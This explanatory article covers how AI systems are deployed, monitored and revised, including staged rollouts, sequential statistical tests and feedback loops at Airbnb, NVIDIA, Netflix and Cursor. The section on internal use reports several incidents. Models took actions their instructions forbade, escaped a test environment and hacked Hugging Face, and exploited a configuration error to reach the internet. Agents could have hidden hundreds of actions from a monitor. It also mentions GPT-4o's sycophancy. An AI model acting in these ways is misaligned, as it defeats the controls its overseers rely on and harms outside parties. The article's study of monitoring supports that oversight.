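# Deployment, monitoring and continuous oversight of AI systems that keep changing

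## How AI systems are built, released and revised

Deployment is the step at which an organisation puts an AI system into use, and monitoring is the repeated measurement of how the system behaves from then on. Monitoring becomes continuous oversight when a person is authorised, or a fixed rule is set up, to change, restrict or withdraw the system in response to the measurements. Many developers release a system to some users first, watch what happens, alter the system and release it again, sometimes several times a year. Diagrams of AI development tend to leave out this repetition and show deployment and monitoring as the last steps. The subject includes predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, as well as chatbots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

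### The parts of a system

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Airbnb engineers, describes an assistant that drafts replies for the home-rental company's customer-support staff. Suppose a guest reports that her host cancelled the night before the trip and asks for a refund. The software searches about ten thousand documents, including help pages, internal policies and past cases, and ranks the results. A language model then drafts two replies from the highest-ranked documents, and a member of staff compares them and decides whether to use one.

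Airbnb's system uses three kinds of model, for retrieval, ranking and writing. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function turns inputs into useful outputs. The AI system includes the models and everything between them and the user: the system prompt (standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation), filters that block or flag unwanted text, tools such as the document search, the serving software that runs the models and carries text back and forth, and the interface. A version is one fixed state of this whole system, so if Airbnb rewrote a single line of the prompt, it would have a new version even though the weights had not changed.

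Governments have adopted a similarly broad definition. The one in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Member states revised the definition in 2023, partly to reflect that some systems keep evolving after release.

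The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. Airbnb is the deployer of its assistant and also partly a developer, since it retrains its models. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama and Qwen, language models that Meta and Alibaba publish for others to adapt, those two companies had already done the larger part of the training. When the work is split this way, a developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer gathers that information and passes it back, according to earlier research cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

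Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome used to judge an output. For the guest's refund, it is the amount the policy grants her. It is less clear which documents a reply should cite, and for that Airbnb uses a person's choice as the standard. If $M$ is the set of documents the model cites and $H$ the set a person cites, the score is $|M \cap H| / |M \cup H|$, the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either. If the model cites *a* and *b* and the person cites *a*, *c* and *d*, they share one of four documents, and the score is 0.25.

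Human judgements of this kind vary with how a company gathers them. Airbnb had reviewers look for conflicts between staff labels and the replies sent to customers. The agreement score for document relevance was 0.436 for labels from an older offline procedure and 0.923 for labels that staff gave during live work.

### Nine stages, and the way back

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University needed a map of AI development in order to sort more than 220 tools for responsible AI. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, divided the life of a system into nine stages, which look like this for an assistant such as Airbnb's:

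1. Value proposition: the organisation works out what problem it has, and whether an AI component would improve on present practice.
2. Problem formulation: it turns the need into technical choices, for instance whether the software should draft replies for staff or answer guests directly.
3. Data collection: the team selects or compiles material, such as past cases, for training and checking the model.
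4. Data processing: it cleans and standardises that material.
5. Statistical modelling: it chooses a type of model and fits it to the data.
6. Testing: it checks that the system runs properly, copes with varied input and has no critical bugs.
7. Validation: it asks whether accuracy, fairness and the like meet the thresholds for release.
8. Deployment: it places the model in the larger process by which the company decides what to tell the guest.
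9. Monitoring: it records how the model behaves over time, and responds.

The list describes building a model better than it describes building a chatbot. It has no stage for writing a system prompt, and a company that buys a finished language model has little to do at stage five. The list also has no stage for retirement. Kuehnert and colleagues use "deployer" more narrowly than usual, to mean the testers, auditors and integrators who check a model and fit it to existing systems.

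*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, also divides the work into nine stages, but it makes data labelling (attaching the ground truth to each record) a separate stage and has a single evaluation stage in place of testing and validation. Deployment and monitoring come last in both lists.

A team may return to earlier stages in either list, even after release. Amershi and colleagues drew their diagram as a line for simplicity, but they warn that the process is not strictly linear and include arrows from evaluation and monitoring back to any earlier stage. A team may find that data from real use look unlike its training data, and go back to collect a more representative sample. It may also return to its first choices about the model when the problem changes or somebody invents a better algorithm.

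In iterative development, the team uses what it learns from the system in use to revise an earlier stage, then works forward again to another release. If Airbnb's staff report that the assistant cannot find the policy on late cancellations, the engineers return to data collection. If Airbnb decided to let the assistant answer guests directly, the team would return to problem formulation.

Few guides claim that AI development and deployment follow a strict sequence. The OECD describes its phases as "not necessarily sequential". The models of data-science work in Carnegie Mellon University's textbook chapter *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models* all include cycles and feedback loops. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, uses one-way arrows in its diagram but says they show only a project's overall direction, and it treats deployment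 as an ongoing process that overlaps with design and development. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* groups integration, deployment and monitoring into one phase, "Operate".

Airbnb's experiment illustrates how the loop runs in practice. While serving customers in the United States, 40 support staff marked which draft they preferred, whether they used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what the search had missed. Fixed rules and a second language model filtered out doubtful labels. The engineers retrained the retrieval, ranking and writing models on the remaining labels, evaluated them, and redeployed them. Updates took weeks, down from three months under the offline procedure.

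After more than 5,000 cases, the share of relevant documents found in the first 75 search results had risen from 0.634 to 0.708, a gain of 11.7 per cent. The live loop's clearer advantage seems to be speed, because this figure slightly overstates its effect on search results. Models that the engineers had retrained on the old offline labels already reached 0.670.

Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA replaced a whole component of an internal assistant because of failures in use. The assistant serves more than 30,000 employees, and in the three months after its release the team collected 495 examples of poor results (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Data Flywheel*). A language model with 70 billion weights had been choosing which part of the system should handle each question. The team replaced it with a model of 8 billion weights that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further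 on examples of the task. The smaller model was 96 per cent accurate and cut the delay by 70 per cent. However, 495 examples is a small number for a workforce of that size, and Shukla and colleagues list limited user feedback among the difficulties they had to work around.

### From DevOps to AgentOps

Software engineers worked in repeated cycles before they had AI products to maintain. Amershi and colleagues recall that Microsoft teams once relied on a programme manager, a developer and a tester, while separate operations staff kept the servers running. DevOps, a contraction of "development" and "operations", combined the developer and tester roles and brought operations staff into the software team. This suited cloud products, which run on the maker's own servers, so the maker can repair them without waiting for customers to install anything. Rao and colleagues write that the field was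 coalescing around DevOps by 2008. Part of the practice is "shifting left", which means using automated tests to check quality earlier in the work.

MLOps applied the idea to machine learning. A model depends on data as well as code, so an MLOps team manages data pipelines and training runs along with the released model. The team also watches for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in which outputs are correct for them.

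In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) define LLMOps as the extension of MLOps to applications of large language models, and AgentOps as the upkeep of agents, which they divide into monitoring, detecting anomalies, locating the cause and resolving it. (AIOps, despite its similar name, is the use of machine learning to automate ordinary IT operations.) They argue that agents need a separate practice because an agent can finish its task without any visible fault and still have failed. A programming agent may complete a build and leave bugs in the product. Similarly, a customer-service agent could refund the wrong amount and close the case.

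It is unclear how established LLMOps and AgentOps are as practices. Rao and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, as concepts that firms have proposed. The researchers judge that DevOps and MLOps tools cover a small part of the measurement that more advanced systems require.

### What can change after release

Developers can change an AI system after release, most obviously by updating the model's weights. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates since its launch, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised new system prompts and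 more guardrails along with better training. A company can tighten or loosen a guardrail such as a filter without changing the model.

An AI system's behaviour can change substantially even when its model weights do not. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to the software around Claude Code, its programming agent, and users complained for six weeks that quality had fallen. None of the three changed the model's weights (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). One altered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Another introduced a bug. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), the software should have cleared the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but it did so again at every later turn, which made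 Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

The remaining change was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, according to its post-mortem. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and the company removed it four days later. Each of the three changes reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so two customers could have been using different versions of the same product on the same afternoon.

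A business's documents change as the business does. Zhao and colleagues cite Airbnb's continually updated policies and procedures as a reason for building their loop. A draft that applied last month's refund rule correctly may be wrong today. Because the library is part of the search tool, editing a policy page strictly speaking creates a new version of the assistant, even if nobody numbers it. Tools that act on the outside world add another risk. Many agents reach them through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and Wang and colleagues warn that a change or mistake in a server's configuration may lead to failed, unintended or unsafe actions.

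Users are not part of the system, but its results can change while the version stays the same if different people use it or its users start to want different things. Airbnb's pilot, for example, served customers in the United States. If the same models and prompt served guests in other countries, different laws would apply and the guests would have different expectations.

Because so much changes after release, deployment and monitoring, the last two of the nine stages, are hard to separate. Kuehnert and colleagues met this difficulty when they sorted their tools. They could usually agree on a label, and two of them, working independently on a small sample, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .883 for stages, where 1 means perfect agreement. But they list among their method's limitations that the boundaries can be fluid, and that deployment and monitoring "often overlap, particularly in iterative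 development processes". They mention this briefly to explain why a tool may not fit a single cell of their table, and they give no example of the overlap.

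## What counts as deployment and what counts as monitoring

Researchers define deployment and monitoring differently, and how far the two overlap depends partly on the definitions. Kuehnert and colleagues define deployment as "the process of deploying the model into a larger decision system". This is a little circular, but it implies that deployment begins once people or programs use a model's output to make decisions. They define monitoring as the way a model's behaviour "is recorded and responded to over time", so that its performance and use do not get significantly or unexpectedly worse.

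Rao and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define the period after deployment but not deployment itself. That period begins when someone puts a system into "at least partial working operation in production or application". Production means the live environment, where real users send requests. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection, whether or not it is continuous.

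Suppose Airbnb's engineers plotted the weekly share of drafts that support staff reject, but nobody was responsible for acting on a rise. The company would be monitoring its assistant by NIST's wording, but it would be doing only half of what the Carnegie Mellon wording requires, because it would record the rejections without responding to them.

NIST's usage has an advantage here. If monitoring includes the response by definition, then a company that charted the rise well but ignored it was not monitoring, which is an odd description. It seems clearer to say that the company monitored but its oversight failed. A participant at a 2025 NIST workshop asked about the response: "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

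However, "any type of measurement" is so broad that a single survey of users would count as monitoring, although a team needs at least two readings to see a change. Rao and colleagues leave open how often teams should measure, and one of their participants asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

The definitions also differ in what a team should watch. Kuehnert and colleagues refer to a model, while Rao and colleagues include the whole system and the components that interact with it directly. Taken literally, Kuehnert and colleagues' definition leaves out a fault in Airbnb's document search, though they would probably want someone to notice it. Their definition is also about degradation, but an assistant that had treated one group of guests unfairly since its first day would need watching even if it had not got worse.

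### Monitoring and its neighbours

An evaluation is a test with chosen inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Rao and colleagues include evaluation among their types of measurement, so the same activity can be both evaluation and monitoring. A team that puts the same 200 refund questions to its live assistant every Monday is both evaluating and monitoring it. The fixed questions make the weekly scores easy to compare, but the team would also have to sample real conversations to learn what guests asked that week.

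Observability, a term software engineers borrowed from control theory, is the extent to which someone can work out what happened inside a system from the records it leaves. It limits what a team can find out, while monitoring is what the team actually measures. If Airbnb stored the search results, the prompt and the version number behind each draft, an engineer could discover months later why one draft promised the wrong refund. If the company kept only the finished text, she could count the wrong drafts but would have to guess the cause.

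An audit compares a system with a set of criteria and delivers findings to the company, the public or a regulator. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audits from assurance, a term they take from business accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process used to build the system. It can take place at any stage and aims for improvement. They note that other researchers use "audit" for both.

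Rao and colleagues list how monitoring relates to auditing as one of their unsettled questions. One reasonable answer is that an audit ends with a judgement, whereas monitoring keeps producing measurements for as long as the system is in use. An auditor can use those measurements as evidence or check whether the company took them properly.

Incident reporting starts when somebody notices a harm, or a near miss, and tells the developer, an authority or a public database. The reports can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to measure, but they do not show how many cases there were in total. Ten complaints about wrong refunds could come from a hundred cases or from a million, and an absence of complaints may only mean that guests did not know where to send them. A workshop participant also told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues do not give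 it a category of its own because they treat it as a method that applies to many kinds of monitoring.

Oversight requires both the information from monitoring and the authority to act on it. Neither a manager who can withdraw the assistant but receives no measurements nor an analyst who has good measurements but no say over releases has both.

### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column gives an example of a measurement each category might include for an assistant like Airbnb's.

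| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of drafts that apply the current refund policy correctly |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Seconds until a draft appears, and hours of downtime per month |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people understand the system? | How often staff send a wrong draft without correcting it |
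| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Share of test attacks in which a guest's message makes the assistant disclose someone else's booking |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Number of stored conversations that the company should already have deleted |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Difference in refusal rates between groups of guests |

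A single accuracy score would miss much of what these categories cover. The assistant could apply every policy correctly but take two minutes per draft, or it could be fast and accurate but leak personal data.

The number of categories, six, is not fixed. The NIST team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, and also asked three language models to sort the abstracts of those papers, telling them that about six categories should be enough. The team revised the draft after participants in its workshops criticised it. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into the revised categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from its collection of papers, which had grown to 87. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

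They also admit that the categories overlap. For example, they discuss sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, under human factors, but it was equally a fault of functionality because the model no longer worked as the company intended.

Rao and colleagues exclude societal indicators and broad economic trends from their scope, yet their category of large-scale impacts is about effects on society. They resolve this by measuring properties of the system that have wide effects, such as a difference in refusal rates between groups of guests. This excludes the number of support jobs that disappear in a city, although an assistant of this kind might well affect it.

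### Hard cases at the edge of deployment

In a shadow run, engineers send copies of real requests to a new version and store its outputs without showing them to anyone, while the current version keeps serving users. When the guest with the cancelled booking writes in, staff see the old version's draft, and the new version's draft goes into a file. Under the Carnegie Mellon definition, the new version is not yet deployed, because no decision depends on it. NIST's wording is less clear. The new version runs in production, but it is hard to call this "working operation" when nobody receives its output. A shadow run is probably best described as an evaluation with real inputs.

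Engineers can compare the hidden drafts with the replies that staff sent, but without some real users they cannot learn whether staff would have accepted the new drafts or how guests would have answered. The new version handles guests' personal data during the run, so some security and compliance checks have to start before anyone sees an output.

All of this assumes that the outputs stay in the file. But an agent's outputs include actions, and an agent that issues refunds would move real money even if nobody read its output. For a true shadow run, engineers have to block the agent's tools or replace them with simulations, so they learn less about how it behaves with the real ones.

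A 1 per cent rollout is an easier case. It counts as deployment, even though an engineer might say that the version has not launched yet. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 cases a month and Airbnb uses a new version for 1 per cent of them. Each month, 2,000 guests would receive replies based on the new version, which is "partial working operation" in NIST's sense. The rollout also meets the Carnegie Mellon definition, since staff use the drafts to decide what to tell those guests.

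The post-deployment period therefore starts with the first small group of users. A company that waited until the full release to start monitoring would miss the period when a fault affected the fewest people. The old version still serves the other 99 per cent, so the team must monitor both versions and record which one wrote each draft.

Deployment can also happen without any decision by the deployer. Many companies rent a language model from a supplier and build a product on it. If the supplier updates the model, those companies are then running a new version of their product, even though their own engineers have changed nothing.

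Neither pair of definitions handles this case well. NIST's post-deployment period for the product began long ago, and the update does not restart it. Under the Carnegie Mellon definition, the supplier has placed a new model in a decision system, but it may not know what the system decides. The supplier can measure how fast the model runs and, if its contracts allow, read the requests. Only the customer can tell whether the refunds were right. Both have to monitor the update, and the customer can do so promptly only if the supplier announces it. A separate legal question is whether such an update creates a modified system under the rules that apply to the product.

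A supplier may add an AI feature to ordinary office software. Participants in NIST's workshops asked when such a feature is too minor to need monitoring, and Rao and colleagues record no agreed answer.

A company that downloads Llama's published weights and runs them on its own servers keeps the same model until it chooses another, so Meta cannot change the one in the company's product or withdraw it if somebody finds a dangerous fault. Publishing weights is not deployment under either definition, because nobody has yet put them into use, and the developer may not know who eventually does.

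### Use inside the developer

Some systems are used only inside the organisation that built them. NVIDIA's internal assistant counts as deployed under both definitions, since staff rely on it for their work. An unreleased model that a few researchers use at an AI company looks more like a prototype, but if they use it for real tasks, it is in partial working operation and the developer is also the deployer.

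*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model trained to work unaided for very long periods. The company calls such use "internal deployment". When the model met an obstacle, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In some sessions it took actions that its instructions or technical restrictions had ruled out. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

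Many controls on AI assistants apply to one action at a time, blocking it, allowing it or asking the user for approval. Over a long session, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. The company also turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions.

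To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had observed no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI published no counts, acknowledged that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, and evaluated its own system.

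Before any public release, OpenAI released a version to some users, watched it, withdrew it, revised it and released it again. This episode contains everything in the Carnegie Mellon definition of monitoring, including the response. Anyone who dated deployment from the public launch would have counted all of it as development.

OpenAI's later pauses are harder to fit into either definition because they also covered models in training and testing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some of the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models affected another company even though nobody had put them to work for users.

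OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights according to how well it did.) OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

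OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans".

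In August the company also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of capability. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. The company had previously monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs, and not every run in which a model used tools.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is continuous oversight in the full sense because a fixed rule connects the measurement to a decision, and OpenAI applies it to models that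 have no users.

In a further pause in September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

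Outside evaluators have also found weaknesses in monitoring. On 22 October, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. These findings are a reason to be cautious when any developer says its monitors have seen nothing serious.

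By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Such activity can begin in a training run or a test, before anyone relies on the model's output, and neither definition of deployment covers that period. Deployment therefore seems too late to begin monitoring a system that can act. It would be safer to begin when the system can first affect anything outside its test environment. This would also cover a shadow run in which someone left the agent's tools connected by mistake.

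### One stage for the assessor

Kim and colleagues, who include both lead authors of the earlier Carnegie Mellon review, define deployment and monitoring separately, in almost the same words as that review. But in the materials they designed for outside assessors, they combine the two into a single stage, "Deployment and Monitoring". This may be partly for convenience, since they also combine value proposition with problem formulation, data collection with data processing, and testing with validation, leaving only statistical modelling as a separate stage.

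The assessor's questions suggest that deployment and monitoring are hard to assess separately. The assessor asks deployers whether they helped plan the rollout, which might be staged, and how they know when to update the model or roll it back. Leaders have to explain who monitors the system and what would cause them to shut it down. A deployer can hardly describe a staged rollout without saying what the team measured before it let in more users.

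Within the joint stage, the assessor grades each topic on a four-point scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", once for the organisation's process and once for the outcome. Monitoring and the response to harm have separate rows. This differs from the group's own definition, which includes the response in monitoring, and is closer to NIST's usage. The separation is also useful because a company can receive a high grade for its measurements and a low one for what it does about them. For example, a company that has never tested its rollback procedure may get no higher than "Basic" for its response.

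Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing and validating. Because neither was in use at the time, the researchers have yet to show how well an assessor can judge deployment and monitoring while both are under way.

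## How deployment and monitoring run together

When a company gradually releases a new version of an AI system, it measures that version in use to decide how widely to release it. It may also train the next version on what users did with this one. If the measurements reveal a fault, the company usually fixes it with another release, which someone also has to measure.

Engineers worked this way before ChatGPT existed. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 18 people who kept machine-learning models running in banking, advertising, self-driving cars and other fields. Ten described releases in several stages, with an evaluation at each. Ten also said they updated their tests with failures from live use. At one company, three people met every week to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected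 more examples of the same kind.

### Expand, hold or withdraw

In a staged rollout, the team randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version and compares them with users still on the old one. Software engineers call this first step a canary test. If the new version clearly fails more often, the team withdraws it. If the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, the team gives the version to more users. If neither is clear yet, the team can keep the share unchanged and collect more cases.

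Both groups have to use the system over the same period. If a storm cancelled thousands of bookings this week, Airbnb's assistant would fail more often whichever version was running, and a team that compared this week's new version with last week's old one might blame the new version for failures the storm caused.

One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about launching a customer-support chatbot in this way. The engineer's team raised the chatbot's share of traffic very slowly, and coworkers reported odd suggestions as they appeared. If a customer asked when a business opened, for example, the model might suggest "9 am" with no basis for it, so the team filtered out any suggestion that contained a time. The version that eventually reached everyone therefore differed from the one the first users had tried.

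How many cases a team needs depends mainly on how small a fault it wants to catch. Suppose that 1 per cent of the current assistant's drafts promise the wrong refund, and the engineers want to detect a rise to 1.5 per cent. The two groups will differ a little by chance alone. The engineers therefore accept a 5 per cent risk of an alarm when the versions are equally good, and they ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call the test's power. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

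$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. For rates of 0.01 and 0.015, the answer is about 7,700 cases per group. The table shows how long that would take, and how long it would take to detect a larger or smaller fault, if the assistant handled 200,000 cases a month.

| Rise in wrong refunds | Cases per group | Time at 1 per cent of traffic | Time at 10 per cent of traffic |
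|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 4 days | 10 hours |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | Nearly 4 months | 12 days |
| 1% to 1.25% | 28,000 | 14 months | 6 weeks |

The engineers could shorten the four months to about ten weeks by using all the traffic on the old version as the comparison group. Even so, the 1 per cent stage is suited to catching gross faults within days, and a version that passes it may still have a small fault that the team can find only by exposing more people to it.

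This is partly why staged releases are slow. An engineer in the interview study said that testing one new idea took more than three months at their company. By their account, 40 or 50 per cent of ideas reached an initial launch, and the company later dropped about half of those. Another engineer had to abandon an experiment that was going well because the company had changed the measure it cared about most. It seems wise to write down the measure and the threshold before the rollout begins, partly because a team that chooses them afterwards can usually find some measure on which its new version looks good.

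An average can miss a fault that affects only some users. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, where they worked. The company records the delay between a viewer pressing play and the film starting. A new version of the app could leave the average delay unchanged but lengthen the longest delays, mostly for people whose connections were already slow. Netflix's engineers consider that a severe fault, so their test compares the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, an assistant's average accuracy might hold steady while its replies to one group of guests get worse.

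### More looks, more false alarms

The calculation above assumes that the engineers look at the results once, after they have collected all 7,700 cases per group. In practice they want to look every day, since a bad version harms people for as long as it runs. But each look is another opportunity for a chance difference to cross the threshold. If the engineers test at the 5 per cent level five times, at equal intervals, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. (It would be 23 per cent if the five tests were independent, but each includes the data from the ones before.)

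According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's developers repeatedly applied tests designed to be used once. To measure the effect, Lindon's team simulated 100 pairs of data streams in which the two versions were identical, and tested at the 5 per cent level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Among standard tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 simulations and Mann–Whitney in 57.

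A sequential test avoids this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. If the engineers plan exactly five looks, they can use a threshold of about 1.6 per cent at each, which keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. Netflix's test allows any number of looks at any time.

It works by drawing a band around each version's results. Let $F(x)$ be the true share of delays that are no longer than $x$. After $n$ observations, the engineers know the observed share, and they can calculate a margin $\varepsilon$ such that the true curve probably lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one. With a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the margin for a single look is

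$$\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The sequential version, which Lindon and colleagues take from the statisticians Howard and Ramdas, is

$$\varepsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en)+0.8\ln(1612/\alpha)}{n}}$$

and it covers every value of $n$ at once. After 1,000 observations, with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the first margin is 0.043 and the second is 0.087. The team therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision, which is the price of being allowed to look whenever it likes. To compare two versions, the test divides the permitted error between them and raises an alarm if their bands separate at any point in the harmful direction. In the same 100 simulations, this test raised no false alarms.

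The test also needs a rule for stopping when nothing is wrong, because otherwise a comparison of two equally good versions could run forever. Developers choose in advance the largest difference they will ignore, and the test ends once the bands rule out anything larger. This gives them a better reason to expand the rollout than the absence of an alarm.

In one trial at Netflix, the sequential test detected longer delays about 65 seconds after the start. In another, a bug prevented some devices from playing anything, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Problems with an AI assistant would seldom be detected this quickly. Netflix has a very large number of viewers, and a film that fails to start is obvious at once, whereas an assistant's mistake, such as a wrong refund, goes unnoticed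 until somebody checks it.

False alarms also become more common when a team watches many measures. With 20 independent measures, each tested once at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. One engineer in the interview study said that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action, and Shankar and colleagues found that tired staff silenced alerts and so risked missing real faults. Another engineer said that measuring was the easy part and that nobody knew where to set the thresholds.

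Sequential tests do not solve the problem of late results. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates an experiment with 500 users. The new version produced results sooner, but they were worth less and more users never produced any, so it was ahead at first and behind by the end. An assistant that closed cases quickly, only for guests to reopen them a week later, could follow the same pattern.

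Their method counts events in each group so far, without forecasting later ones, and gives a margin of error that stays valid as more results arrive. They tried it on a real canary test of software in which some devices ran out of memory. It detected the increase almost immediately, though this fault can take minutes or hours to cause a crash. But they warn that such a test is meant to report honestly what is known so far, and that declaring a winner early would require strong assumptions about the future.

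### Users' responses as training data

The measurements used to decide a rollout can also train the next version. Airbnb's support staff label drafts by hand, and each round of retraining takes weeks. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has shortened the cycle to about five hours for Composer, its own model for writing and editing code. It does this by inferring the rewards for reinforcement learning (RL) from how users respond to the model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026.

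Developers usually train such models on simulated programming tasks. They can imitate a programmer's computer quite closely, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes her mind and rejects work she dislikes. Cursor trains on real sessions to avoid this mismatch. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, which is a saved state of the model's weights.
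2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards, numbers that score what the model did.
3. Training adjusts all of the weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for any significant loss of quality.
5. If the results are good, the company deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it supply the next cycle.

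Cursor keeps its training cycles short because reinforcement learning works best on-policy, meaning that the model in training is the one that produced the data. If each cycle took a month, Cursor would be correcting the behavior of a model it had since changed. Users' responses are also a noisy measure of quality, so the company needs large batches of them to improve the model.

Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups of users. The company reported that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent.

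Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. The gains are small but could well be real. If users had expressed dissatisfaction in one follow-up in ten before the change, Cursor would have needed about 140,000 follow-ups per group to detect the reported fall reliably, which is probably not many for a service of its size. A greater concern is that part of the reward comes from the model's edits, so the first result may closely match what the training was designed to increase. A count of bugs in the same code a month later would be more independent evidence that the programmers were better off.

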